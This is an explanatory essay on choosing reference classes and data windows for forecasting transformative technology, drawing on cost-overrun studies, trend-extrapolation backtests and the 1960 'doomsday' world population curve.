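# Choosing timescales and reference classes when forecasting transformative technology

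## What a forecast takes from the past

Forecasting transformative technology means estimating when a new technology will change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and how quickly the change will come. Most such forecasts today concern artificial intelligence, and "transformative AI" is the usual term for AI that has an effect on this scale. Anyone who makes such a forecast has to draw on the past, which means deciding which past events are comparable and how far back to look.

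World economic growth shows how much those decisions can change a forecast. Suppose we want to predict how fast gross world product, the estimated value of everything the world economy produces in a year, will grow over the next century. Extrapolating from the last 20 years gives roughly 3% a year. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that standard extrapolations also give about 3% or less. At 3%, output doubles every 23 years and is about 19 times larger after a century. The last 200 years give a lower average because they include the slow decades at the start of the industrial era. If growth were 2% a year instead of 3%, output would be only seven times larger after a century.

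The last 10,000 years support two very different forecasts. Average growth over that period must have been tiny, since even 1% a year would have multiplied output by about 10<sup>43</sup>. A forecaster who projects the average forward therefore predicts something close to stagnation. But growth also sped up over the period, and a forecaster can project that acceleration instead. Roodman (2020) did this for the funder Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Davidson reports that the resulting model gives a 50% probability that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, which means a doubling time of under three years.

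The same historical record therefore yields forecasts of near-stagnation, steady growth and explosive growth, all without arithmetical errors. The forecasters differ in their data window, the period of the past from which they estimate a trend. They may also disagree about trend breaks, dates when the rate of change of a series shifts lastingly. Someone who sees the industrial revolution as a trend break has a reason to discard everything before it, while someone who sees it as one stage of a long acceleration has a reason to keep the earlier millennia. Other forecasters count cases instead of fitting a trend. They start with a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable to the one in question, and a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within that class.

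### One case, many classes

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the trouble with reference classes using an imaginary John Smith, who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. Suppose that 98 in 100 men of 30 survive another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer do (Venn invented the numbers). All three frequencies can be correct, and Smith belongs to all three classes. The frequencies alone do not determine his chance of surviving the year, because they do not show which class is the right one for him. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, a name that comes from Hans Reichenbach.

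An obvious remedy is to look for people who resemble Smith more closely, such as 30-year-old men in India with cancer. Venn and Reichenbach both favored narrow classes, provided that enough cases remained for reliable statistics. Narrowing a class can soon leave too few. If an outcome occurs in about half of all cases, the standard error of a frequency based on *n* independent cases is √(0.25/*n*). That is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases, 5 with 100, and 16 with 10. A class that matches Smith in every respect contains only Smith, whose outcome is not yet known.

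Narrowing also gives no guidance when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An English patient with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, and the two statistics are compatible with nearly all such patients dying there or nearly all recovering. A doctor would probably go by the tuberculosis and ignore the nationality, which is sensible, but the reason comes from knowledge of disease rather than from the percentages.

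Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a reference class mostly remains even if we treat probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies. Someone who wants their beliefs to be reasonable still needs a reason to be guided by one frequency rather than another.

### Inside and outside views

Psychologists came to reference classes by studying why plans so regularly go wrong. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information from distributional information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels usually sell. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional information.

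The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even after long experience of missed deadlines. A planner thinks through the steps of the project, and each possible mishap looks unlikely. But if ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Forecasters now call this approach the inside view, which predicts from the particular causes and details of the case at hand. The outside view predicts from how comparable cases turned out, without trying to work out exactly what will go wrong.

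*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. A team in Israel was writing a school curriculum, and its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had shared the team's first guess while already knowing the facts behind the better forecast, and had not thought to use them until asked.

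Kahneman and Tversky did not want experts to throw away what they knew about a case. They proposed a blend:

corrected forecast = *m* + *ρ*(*x* − *m*)

Kahneman and Tversky suggested correcting an expert's intuitive estimate with the formula *m* + *ρ*(*x* − *m*), where *m* is the average of the reference class, *x* is the expert's estimate, and *ρ* is the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes. The formula allows for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low values to be followed by more ordinary ones. They had not tested it systematically. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The editor believes they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a rough correlation of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800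 copies. If the editor had no skill, *ρ* would be zero and the forecast would be the class average.

### The record in construction

Roads and railways provided a better test. Flyvbjerg found that large rail projects overran their budgets by 44.7% on average, bridges and tunnels by 33.8% and roads by 20.4%. Overruns did not shrink over the 70 years of data. As a remedy, Flyvbjerg developed reference class forecasting for the British government, which turns the outside view into a routine. The forecaster picks a class of finished projects, charts how far each one overran, and places the new project in that distribution. The class for roads had 172 projects, and 80% of them overran by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate, so a road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. The equivalent addition for rail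 is 57%.

Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5% in 39 British transport projects approved under the new rule, compared with 38% before it. This comparison is rough because the 38% comes from an earlier study of 50 large public procurement projects, and Park's data leave out projects that sponsors cancelled. A comparison with American projects is more informative. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of finishing within budget, and 62% of their projects did so. American planners, who did not use the method, aimed for 70%, but only 53% of their 68 projects finished within budget. With only 39 projects, the British margin above 50% could easily be due to chance, but the American shortfall is too large to be explained by chance.

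The method corrected the typical budget, but individual projects remained hard to predict. The British results in Park's data range from 58% under budget to 176% over. An outside view also doesn't make up for a bad starting figure. Planners used reference class forecasting on HS2, Britain's high-speed railway, but the expected cost still rose from £35–45 billion (in 2019 prices) to between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. In *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, Budzier (2026) attributes the increase to a base estimate that was too low before planners added a percentage for overruns. Budzier's own firm supplied the HS2 analysis, and an official review judged that the percentage was also too low, so both figures may have contributed.

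Still, these conditions are close to ideal for forecasting, because many projects have been finished, they resemble one another in the ways that matter for budgeting, and everyone can agree on what a cost overrun is.

### What transformative technology lacks

A forecaster of transformative technology has almost none of this. If the agricultural and industrial revolutions set the standard, the obvious reference class has two members. With so few cases, it is hard even to tell which features define the class. Venn made fun of a similar problem in the work of the economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons held that someone who sees a shark for the first time, with a pilot fish beside it, should put the odds at 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. Venn asked what would count as a repetition, and whether the ocean, the season, or the species of shark mattered.

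Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power have no fleet of past fusion plants to draw on, so they use overrun statistics from other large industrial and nuclear projects. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) calls this the only practical option at present, but notes that fusion projects may not have the same pattern of risks.

Claims to be without precedent deserve some suspicion, though. Project managers routinely see their projects as more unusual than they are, which Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls uniqueness bias. Every patient is unique too, and medicine has made progress by studying what patients have in common. A harder problem, which Kahneman and Tversky saw when they introduced the outside view, is that a forecast that stays near the class average will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything yet observed.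 They replied that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, and that this is usually not worthwhile. That is probably true for a publisher, but their reply is much weaker for someone asking about transformative AI, because the question is about an exceptional outcome.

Long-range forecasters also get little feedback, since a forecast for 2060 can't be checked for decades. Weather forecasters learn the result every day, and their temperature ranges hold about as often as they should. Other people do much worse. Kahneman and Tversky cited a review of many studies by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in which ranges that should have missed 2% of the time typically missed more than 25% of the time. Sempere (2023) writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that people who have proved their skill on questions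 that resolve within months are an imperfect fit for long-term ones.

A forecast also needs a clearly defined outcome. Two people could look at the same economy and disagree about whether AI had yet changed it as much as industrialization did. Small changes in the stated outcome can also change the forecast a lot. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applied a range of reference classes to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). These classes gave probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that it causes human extinction by 2070. When the outcome was AI control over the resources that humans now hold, the range was 5% to 60%.

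Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. A reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends stating probabilities even where no clear reference class exists, partly because forecasters who give a number put their reputations at stake. The reply is right that a vague forecast cannot be scored, but a precise forecast deserves trust only if earlier forecasts made in the same way have scored well.

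### Four choices

Forecasts of transformative technology differ mostly in four choices. It helps to consider each one separately, because a forecaster can make one well and another badly.

The base rate for AI depends on its reference class, which might be the great economic revolutions, ordinary inventions, or research goals that scientists announced and then pursued for decades.

Forecasters have to choose how far back to look. A short, recent window covers conditions like today's but may be unusual, while a longer one averages out the noise but includes periods that may no longer be relevant.

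Changing the variable being compared can create a reference class where none seemed to exist. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but much easier to compare by percentage overrun. A change of variable can also hide what matters. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that past performance is a good guide to progress on tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but a poor guide to progress on tasks it cannot yet do, which should produce most of the future economic gains.

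*Which curve.* Two people can agree on the class, the window and the variable and still draw different lines through the same points. In a comment on the essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman gives the growth equation roughly as

*g* = *s* · *y*<sup>*B*</sup>

where *y* is the size of the economy, *g* its growth rate and *s* a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate stays the same however large the economy gets, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *B* is one, an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. Any value above zero produces hyperbolic growth, in which the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The forecaster has to estimate *B* from data, so the choice of window comes back in: a few decades of steady growth fit a value near zero, and the long acceleration before them fits a higher one.

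## How the length of the data window changes a forecast

The simplest way to extrapolate a trend is to assume that its average past yearly growth will continue. In a simple model, we can calculate exactly how the noise in a short window trades off against the outdated years in a long one.

### A random walk with drift

Let *y* be the logarithm of the quantity we want to forecast, so that steady percentage growth makes *y* rise in a straight line. Suppose *y* follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation *σ*. The shocks are permanent, so one bad year lowers every later value of *y*.

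A forecaster who averages the last *m* yearly changes gets an estimate of the drift with variance *σ*²/*m*. To forecast *h* years ahead, they multiply the estimate by *h*, so its error adds *h*²*σ*²/*m* to the expected squared error. The shocks of the next *h* years add another *hσ*², which no amount of past data could remove. Together these give:

expected squared error = *σ*²*h*(1 + *h*/*m*)

For a forecast 30 years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is 120*σ*² with a 10-year data window and 39*σ*² with a 100-year window. If yearly shocks are typically 3%, the typical errors are about 33% and 19% on the logarithmic scale.

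The long window does well because the drift never changes. Suppose it changed by *δ* ten years ago. Ninety of the 100 years now reflect the old drift, so the long window misjudges the new one by 0.9*δ*, and after 30 years the forecast is off by 27*δ*. That adds 729*δ*² to its expected squared error of 39*σ*². The short window contains only the new drift, so its expected squared error is still 120*σ*². This is the smaller error only when 729*δ*² is more than 81*σ*², or when *δ* is more than *σ*/3. With 3% shocks, annual trend growth would have to change by more than one percentage point.

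In this model the threshold is *σ*/3 at every horizon, so longer forecasts don't call for longer windows. The noise in the estimated drift and the bias from the old data both grow in proportion to *h*, which therefore cancels out of the comparison. But the choice of window matters more at longer horizons. If the drift has not changed, the two windows give 1.1*σ*² and 1.01*σ*² one year ahead, a negligible difference, and 1,100*σ*² and 200*σ*² a century ahead.

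The threshold depends much more on how long ago the break happened. If the short window covers the *b* years since the break, it gives the smaller error when

*δ* > *σ*√(1/*b* + 1/(*m* − *b*))

With *m* at 100, the threshold is 0.46*σ* five years after a break and 0.20*σ* forty years after. The threshold equals the standard error of the difference between average growth before and after the break, so a break just big enough to justify dropping the old data is one standard error in size. Conventional tests require about two, so someone who waits for statistically significant evidence of a break will often keep old data that makes the forecast worse.

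### The formula and 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on the costs of real technologies. They began with 66 and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of these were chemicals, but the set also included transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. They dropped the rest, including crude oil and nuclear power. They chose the technologies using each one's whole record, which no forecaster at the time would have had, so the results apply to technologies that turned out to improve.

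They backtested the method by fitting it to data up to a past date and scoring it on what came later. At each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise so that they could pool technologies as different as milk and memory chips. Estimating the noise from only five changes is enough, by their calculation, to double the expected scaled squared error.

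After that adjustment, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent of the last. Real shocks tend to persist, so one disappointing year often follows another. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones at almost every horizon.

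The 63% was chosen to match the errors, so the agreement in overall size is partly built in. The agreement in shape across 20 horizons is better evidence. Estimates taken directly from the cost records averaged only 25%, which was too low to explain the errors. The higher figure may compensate for trend breaks, which the model leaves out.

Persistent shocks make short windows riskier, because a run of bad years looks like a change in trend. With a carry-over of 63%, the threshold in the 30-year example rises from 0.33*σ* to about 0.44*σ*.

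Farmer and Lafond also varied the window. Forecast errors fell as it grew from 4 years to 16, roughly as they would if each technology's drift had stayed constant, so the longest window was the best. Few technologies had records long enough to test much longer windows, although the five that allowed a 35-year window showed a similar pattern. For ordinary technologies, data from a decade or two back therefore seem well worth keeping. These results don't settle whether data from centuries back are also worth keeping. Farmer and Lafond note that computing has improved at an accelerating rate over long spans, so a constant rate may be a fair description only for 50 years or less.

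The technologies that improved fastest were also the noisiest. On the fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year has yearly noise of about 10%. Even with independent shocks, a 10-year window would beat a 100-year one only if the technology's trend changed by more than three percentage points a year. A modest change in the pace of a fast-moving technology is therefore a poor reason to discard its older data.

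### Keeping some of the old data

A forecaster who knows that a trend has broken can also use a window that starts somewhat before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this is often the best choice. When there are only ten years of new data, the first few old years reduce the noise a lot and add little bias. In the random walk model, the best share of the window to fill with old data is

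share = *σ*²/(2*bδ*²)

In the worked example with *δ* = *σ*/3, the best window takes 45% of its data from before the break, which makes it about 18 years long. Its error at 30 years is 100*σ*², compared with 120*σ*² for both the 10-year and 100-year windows. The best share of pre-break data is larger when the break is small or recent. Old data are also more useful when the series was less volatile before the break than after it.

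This formula needs the date and size of the break, which can be estimated only roughly from real data. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways of dealing with this problem on simulated series, running each case 5,000 times and forecasting one step ahead. A forecaster can estimate the date of the break and use only later data, or also estimate its size and apply the formula. Cross-validation requires neither estimate, because it tries many starting points for the window and keeps the one that would have best forecast the most recent quarter of the data. A forecaster can also average the forecasts from all the starting points.

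With 100 observations and no break, cross-validation and simple averaging both raised the squared error by about 3% compared with using all the data. With a small break halfway through, cross-validation cut the error by 17%, averaging by 18%, and estimating the date of the break and discarding everything earlier by 14%. With a large break, cross-validation and estimating the date each cut it by 51%, and averaging by 45%. Using the formula for the best share of old data to keep generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because the formula's inputs were such rough estimates.

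These gains depend on the breaks that Pesaran and Timmermann chose to simulate, but a 3% loss when nothing has changed is small enough to accept for protection against a break. Looking for breaks can also make forecasts worse. In one set of simulations, the noise increased but the underlying relationship stayed the same, and estimating a break date and dropping the earlier data could make errors 21% larger.

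Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, derived the exact effect of averaging forecasts across windows for a random walk whose drift has a single break. Every window ends in the present, so recent years appear in all of them and count most, while the oldest years appear only in the longest windows. The table applies their result to the example above and gives the expected squared error 30 years ahead, in units of *σ*², assuming any break happened ten years ago.

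| Data used to estimate the drift | No break | Break of *σ*/3 | Break of *σ* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last 10 years | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Last 18 years | 80 | 100 | 258 |
| Last 100 years | 39 | 120 | 768 |
| Average of all windows from 5 to 100 years | 46 | 95 | 490 |

Averaging is nearly as good as the 100-year window when nothing has changed, and in the middle column it beats the best single window. But after a large break it is four times worse than using only the last ten years. Someone with strong reasons to think a large break has occurred should rely on recent data rather than average in a century of data out of caution.

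Pesaran and Pick also tested averaging on weekly returns from 20 stock index futures. The typical error was 3.2% lower than with windows that began at the last detected break, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight markets. Compared with using all the data, averaging reduced the error by only 0.2%, and the difference was not significant in any market. Weekly stock returns are almost entirely noise, so they contained very little trend to estimate, whatever the window.

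When a trend has changed more than once, the most recent data are not always the most relevant. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that if a trend changes and later changes back, the oldest data may be a better guide than data from the period in between. Two decades of slow growth might be a lasting change or a long slump, and it may not be possible to tell which from the growth figures alone.

### Damping the trend

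Choosing a window deals with breaks that have already happened. The trend may also break after the forecast is made, and all the calculations so far assume that it won't. One way to allow for this is to let the projected trend fade. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, did so with the formula

forecast = *S* + *T*(*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*<sup>*h*</sup>)

where *S* is the current level of the series, *T* is its current trend per period and *φ* is a damping factor that the forecaster fits to the data. If *φ* is 1, the trend continues in a straight line. If *φ* is 0.9, each step is a tenth smaller than the one before, and the forecast never rises by more than nine times the current trend, however far ahead it goes.

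They tested damping on 1,001 series Makridakis and colleagues assembled for a forecasting competition, mostly sales figures, economic statistics and population data. In that competition, methods that continued a straight line had typically overshot at longer horizons. Damping cut the average error from 18.1% to 16.2%. It made little difference one step ahead, where the error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% without, but 18 steps ahead it cut the error from 24.8% to 21.7%. The median error fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, which suggests much of the benefit came from avoiding a few very bad forecasts.

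Those 18 steps were months, though. Forecasts of yearly series went only six years ahead. In a smaller sample of 111 series, damping made little difference to the yearly ones. Most of the yearly series had strong trends, so the fitting procedure left about 80% of them undamped.

Later competitions mostly supported damping. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, reports that when he and McKenzie fitted the method to the 3,003 series of the third Makridakis competition, known as M3, it damped the trend in 84% of them. In about half of those, almost no trend remained in the forecast. Theta, another method, was more accurate than damping in that competition, but it also reduces the trend, by projecting only half the slope of a line fitted to the data. *The M4 Competition* later extended the tests to 100,000 series and 61 methods. Its benchmark was the average of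 three smoothing methods, one with no trend, one with a straight-line trend and one with a damped trend.

Gardner acknowledges that damping can underestimate growth when a series has a strong trend, as many measures of new technology do. He also cites Steven Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts about new technologies and markets and found that the largest errors came from projecting accelerating growth. This evidence is a good reason to be wary of extrapolating an acceleration, but a weaker reason to expect a strong, steady trend to fade.

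When a recent trend and the long-term trend disagree, one compromise is to adjust the recent trend toward the long-term one. Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommended this in a checklist for cautious forecasting, but Gardner replied that he knew of no evidence for it. A lasting change in a long-term trend always looks like a short-term departure at first. When sales of a maturing product level off, a forecaster who relies on its earlier growth will overestimate future sales. Similarly, when growth accelerates, relying on the slower past would produce a forecast that is too low.

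### How little a long series shows about slow change

A century of yearly data provides far fewer than 100 pieces of evidence about slow changes. A swing that takes 50 years to complete appears only twice, and using daily figures would not add a third. Müller and Watson stress in *Low-Frequency Econometrics* that economic series of typical length contain only limited information about long-run movements.

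They built a forecasting method around this in an earlier-published line of work on prediction ranges.

In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (2016), Müller and Watson took quarterly American data from 1947 to 2014 and reduced each series of about 270 figures to 13. One is the overall average, and the other 12 measure how closely the series follows waves of different lengths, the shortest lasting about 11 years. They discarded faster fluctuations because these can be a misleading guide to slow ones.

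They used those 13 numbers to calculate ranges for average growth over the next 10 to 75 years. The calculation allows for drift in the underlying growth rate, which cannot be ruled out with so few numbers.

Even small random changes in the drift add large errors to long-range forecasts. Suppose the drift in the earlier model moves randomly each year by a typical amount of *σ*/20. This adds only a quarter of one percent to the variance of next year's growth, too little to notice from one year to the next. But each movement affects every later year, so the resulting squared error grows roughly with the cube of the horizon. With a 100-year window, it adds 24*σ*² to the original formula's 39*σ*² after 30 years, and 359*σ*² to its 131*σ*² after 75 years. These figures exclude the error that past movements add to the estimate of the drift.

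### Curves that agree until the data end

The same shortage of evidence makes it hard to choose between curves. Suppose a quantity grew by an average of 10% a year over 20 years, measured on the logarithmic scale. One forecaster might fit a constant rate of 10%, another a rate that rises steadily from 8% to 12%, and a third a rate that falls steadily from 12% to 8%. All three curves start and finish at the same points, and the second and third never differ from the first by more than about 10%.

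If each forecaster extends their curve for another 30 years, the accelerating curve ends up 4.5 times as high as the straight one and 20 times as high as the decelerating one. The 20 years of data aren't enough to show which forecaster is right. With yearly noise of 10%, the standard error on the yearly change in the growth rate is about 0.4 percentage points, twice the difference in that change between either bent curve and the straight one.

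Hyperbolic growth makes the disagreement more extreme. Roodman's growth equation with an exponent *B* of 0.2 produces nearly the same acceleration within the 20 years, and that curve also stays within about 10% of the straight one, but it reaches infinity about 41 years after the data end.

### Comparing curves with an expanding window

A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for a curve, and a backtest is a fairer comparison. In an expanding-window backtest, the forecaster picks an early date, fits every candidate curve to only the data available by then, and records each curve's forecasts. They then move the date forward a year, refit the curves with the new data included, and forecast again. Once they reach the end of the record, they compare the curves' errors at each forecast horizon. A rolling-window backtest, the kind that Farmer and Lafond ran, drops the oldest year whenever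 it adds a new one. Running both kinds shows whether the older data improved the forecasts. Epoch AI has used a backtest to compare curves for AI capabilities.

Lunsford and West (2023) designed a backtest for very long economic forecasts. They used data from 23 mostly developed countries, usually beginning in the 1870s, and started forecasting between 1918 and 1939. Their models, which include Müller and Watson's, forecast growth in output per person, productivity growth, inflation and interest rates up to 50 years ahead. That leaves about a century of later data for scoring the forecasts.

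Even a century contains only two separate 50-year periods. Having 23 countries helps, but they aren't 23 independent samples, because the same wars and depressions struck many of them at once. Overlapping periods also make a backtest look larger than it is. With 200 years of data, a forecaster who reserves the first 50 for fitting can make 121 forecasts of the level 30 years ahead. But neighboring forecasts share 29 of their 30 years, and only five separate 30-year periods fit in the remaining 150 years. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial sets of technologies with the same overlaps and checked how much the scores varied by chance.

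A backtest can include more short-range forecasts than long-range ones, but the short-range ones do little to show which curve is right. Two years after the data end, the accelerating and constant curves in the 20-year example differ by about 4%, while two years of shocks typically move the outcome by 14%. The difference between the curves becomes large only in forecasts over decades, for which a backtest has the fewest independent results.

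## Population forecasts

World population grew faster and faster for centuries and then slowed, so it is a good test of how far to trust a long record of acceleration. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted nearly two thousand years of population estimates with a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The fit was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, and they named the exact day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. When that date passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

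### Where the infinity comes from

In the simplest model of a population, the growth rate stays the same however many people there are. Biologists often assume instead that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might get better at feeding and protecting itself, and so grow faster. (The economist Michael Kremer later made a related argument about population and technology.) They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, *N*:

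*dN*/*dt* = *aN*<sup>1+*k*</sup>

Dividing both sides by *N* gives a growth rate of *aN*<sup>*k*</sup>, which is Roodman's equation for the economy with *k* in place of *B*. To solve it, move the *N* terms to one side and integrate from a starting year *t*₁, when the population is *N*₁:

1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup> = 1/*N*₁<sup>*k*</sup> − *ka*(*t* − *t*₁)

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so if *k* is above zero it reaches zero at a definite date, *t*₀. As 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup> approaches zero, *N* grows without limit. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the date, and rearranging gives the population before it:

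*t*₀ = *t*₁ + 1/(*kaN*₁<sup>*k*</sup>)

*N* = 1/[*ka*(*t*₀ − *t*)]<sup>1/*k*</sup>

The time left is therefore 1 divided by the product of *k* and the current growth rate. If *k* is 1 and the population is growing by 1.5% a year, the infinity is 67 years away.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running up to 1958. They left 1958 itself out of the calculations and arrived at this formula:

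*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

The exponent of 0.99 makes *k* almost exactly 1, so a population twice as large grows about twice as fast. Each doubling then takes about half the remaining time. On the fitted curve, population doubles from 2.8 billion in 1960 to 5.6 billion in about 1993, doubles again by 2010 and again by about 2019, and goes through infinitely many doublings before the end of 2026.

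The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, a close fit for such a long period. The next table compares the formula's mid-year values with rounded United Nations population estimates for years after the paper came out.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

The formula's predictions were too low for more than three decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, population was still above the formula's figure.

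### The argument in *Science*

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to a warning that any population growing at an accelerating rate was heading for trouble. He did not expect an infinite population. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one possibility. Its subtitle said that population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. But the text also said "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which gave readers some reason to take it for a forecast.

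Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists an exchange in *Science* that began with two batches of letters in 1961. Umpleby later described it as a dispute between demographers, who worked from fertility and mortality, and natural scientists, who also considered people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources. In 1962 von Foerster and colleagues published a letter on the difference between projections and forecasts. A projection is a calculation of what would happen if certain assumptions held, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen.

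Basic biology made it predictable that the curve would fail before 2026. Few countries have ever recorded more than about 55 births a year per 1,000 people. Even if nobody died, a population with that birth rate would grow by only 5.5% a year, and the growth rate in the formula passes that level in about 2009. The stated uncertainty of 5.5 years covered only errors in fitting the curve, not the possibility that population would stop following it.

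In *Science*, James Serrin's letter "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987) compared the formula with new population figures. Population was indeed ahead in 1987, at about 5 billion compared with the formula's 4.7 billion. But the growth rate no longer followed the curve. It had fallen from more than 2% a year in the 1960s to about 1.8%, while the formula implied 2.5%. Population was still ahead only because it had grown unusually fast in the decades after the Second World War.

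This also explains why accounts of the formula's failure give such different dates. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence to the 1960s, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) to the late 1970s, and *End of the world in 2026?* to around 2000. A change in the growth rate takes decades to show up clearly in the total, so anyone checking a growth curve should compare growth rates as well as levels.

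### The demographic transition

In the demographic transition, death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, while birth rates stay about the same. Population grows quickly until birth rates fall too, and then growth slows. Population Connection's *New United Nations Population Estimates and Projections* reports that every country had begun this transition by 2021, though at very different times and speeds.

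Growth that comes from falling death rates has a limit. If a country has 40 births and 30 deaths a year per 1,000 people, its population grows by 1% a year. Cutting deaths to 10 raises growth to 3%, but eliminating all deaths would add only one more percentage point. The 1960 formula combined births and deaths into a single growth rate, so it projected the acceleration without this limit.

Forecasters in 1960 could have known about the demographic transition. Birth rates in western Europe had fallen a long way since the late nineteenth century, and Japan's had dropped steeply in the 1950s. But in most of Asia, Africa and Latin America, death rates were falling and birth rates had hardly moved. A forecaster therefore had to decide whether Europe and Japan were the right reference class for the rest of the world.

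Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, reports that the UN based its 1958 projections on the theory of the demographic transition. Those projections gave 6.28 billion people for 2000, 3.6% above the UN's 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion. The doomsday formula, published in 1960, was about 16% too high. Extrapolating from a short period of data was even less accurate. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, continuing the growth rate of 1950–60 would produce 7.41 billion people by 2000, which is 22% too high.

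The UN was partly lucky, because its large errors in birth and death rates mostly canceled out in the total. Keilman found that the 1958 projections overestimated the yearly birth rate by an average of 5.5 per 1,000 people and the death rate by 7 per 1,000. The demographers were right that birth rates would fall, but both birth and death rates fell much further than they expected.

### Refitting the curve

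Von Foerster and colleagues offered a kind of backtest. They wrote that, using the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, predictions from the curve would have been converging on the same date over a thousand years.

More recent fits cast doubt on this. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. For the first several thousand years, population grew roughly exponentially, taking about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then accelerated slowly, and the curve that fits the data up to 1700 does not reach infinity until 3130. If population had stayed on that curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. The data from 1700 to 2000 follow a much steeper hyperbola that reaches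 infinity in 2030, so the choice of period shifts the date by 1,100 years.

If growth is hyperbolic with *k* equal to 1, 1/*N* plotted against time is a straight line that slopes down to zero. Yakovenko found that the line became about four times steeper around 1700, and attributed this to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. After 2000 the data bend away from the line and do not reach zero.

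Others have found different breaks. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) fits a single hyperbola from 1400 to about 1950 and concludes that the Industrial Revolution did not boost population growth. The coefficients for that period imply an infinite population in about 2037. Those for the centuries before 1200 imply one in about 2013, far from Yakovenko's 3130.

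Part of the difficulty is that population figures for the distant past are rough estimates. Even recent figures can be badly wrong. Between 1951 and 1996, the UN changed its estimate of the world's 1950 population seventeen times. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people instead of the expected 123 million. Estimates for the year 1000 are far less certain, and a curve fitted to two thousand years of population data depends heavily on them.

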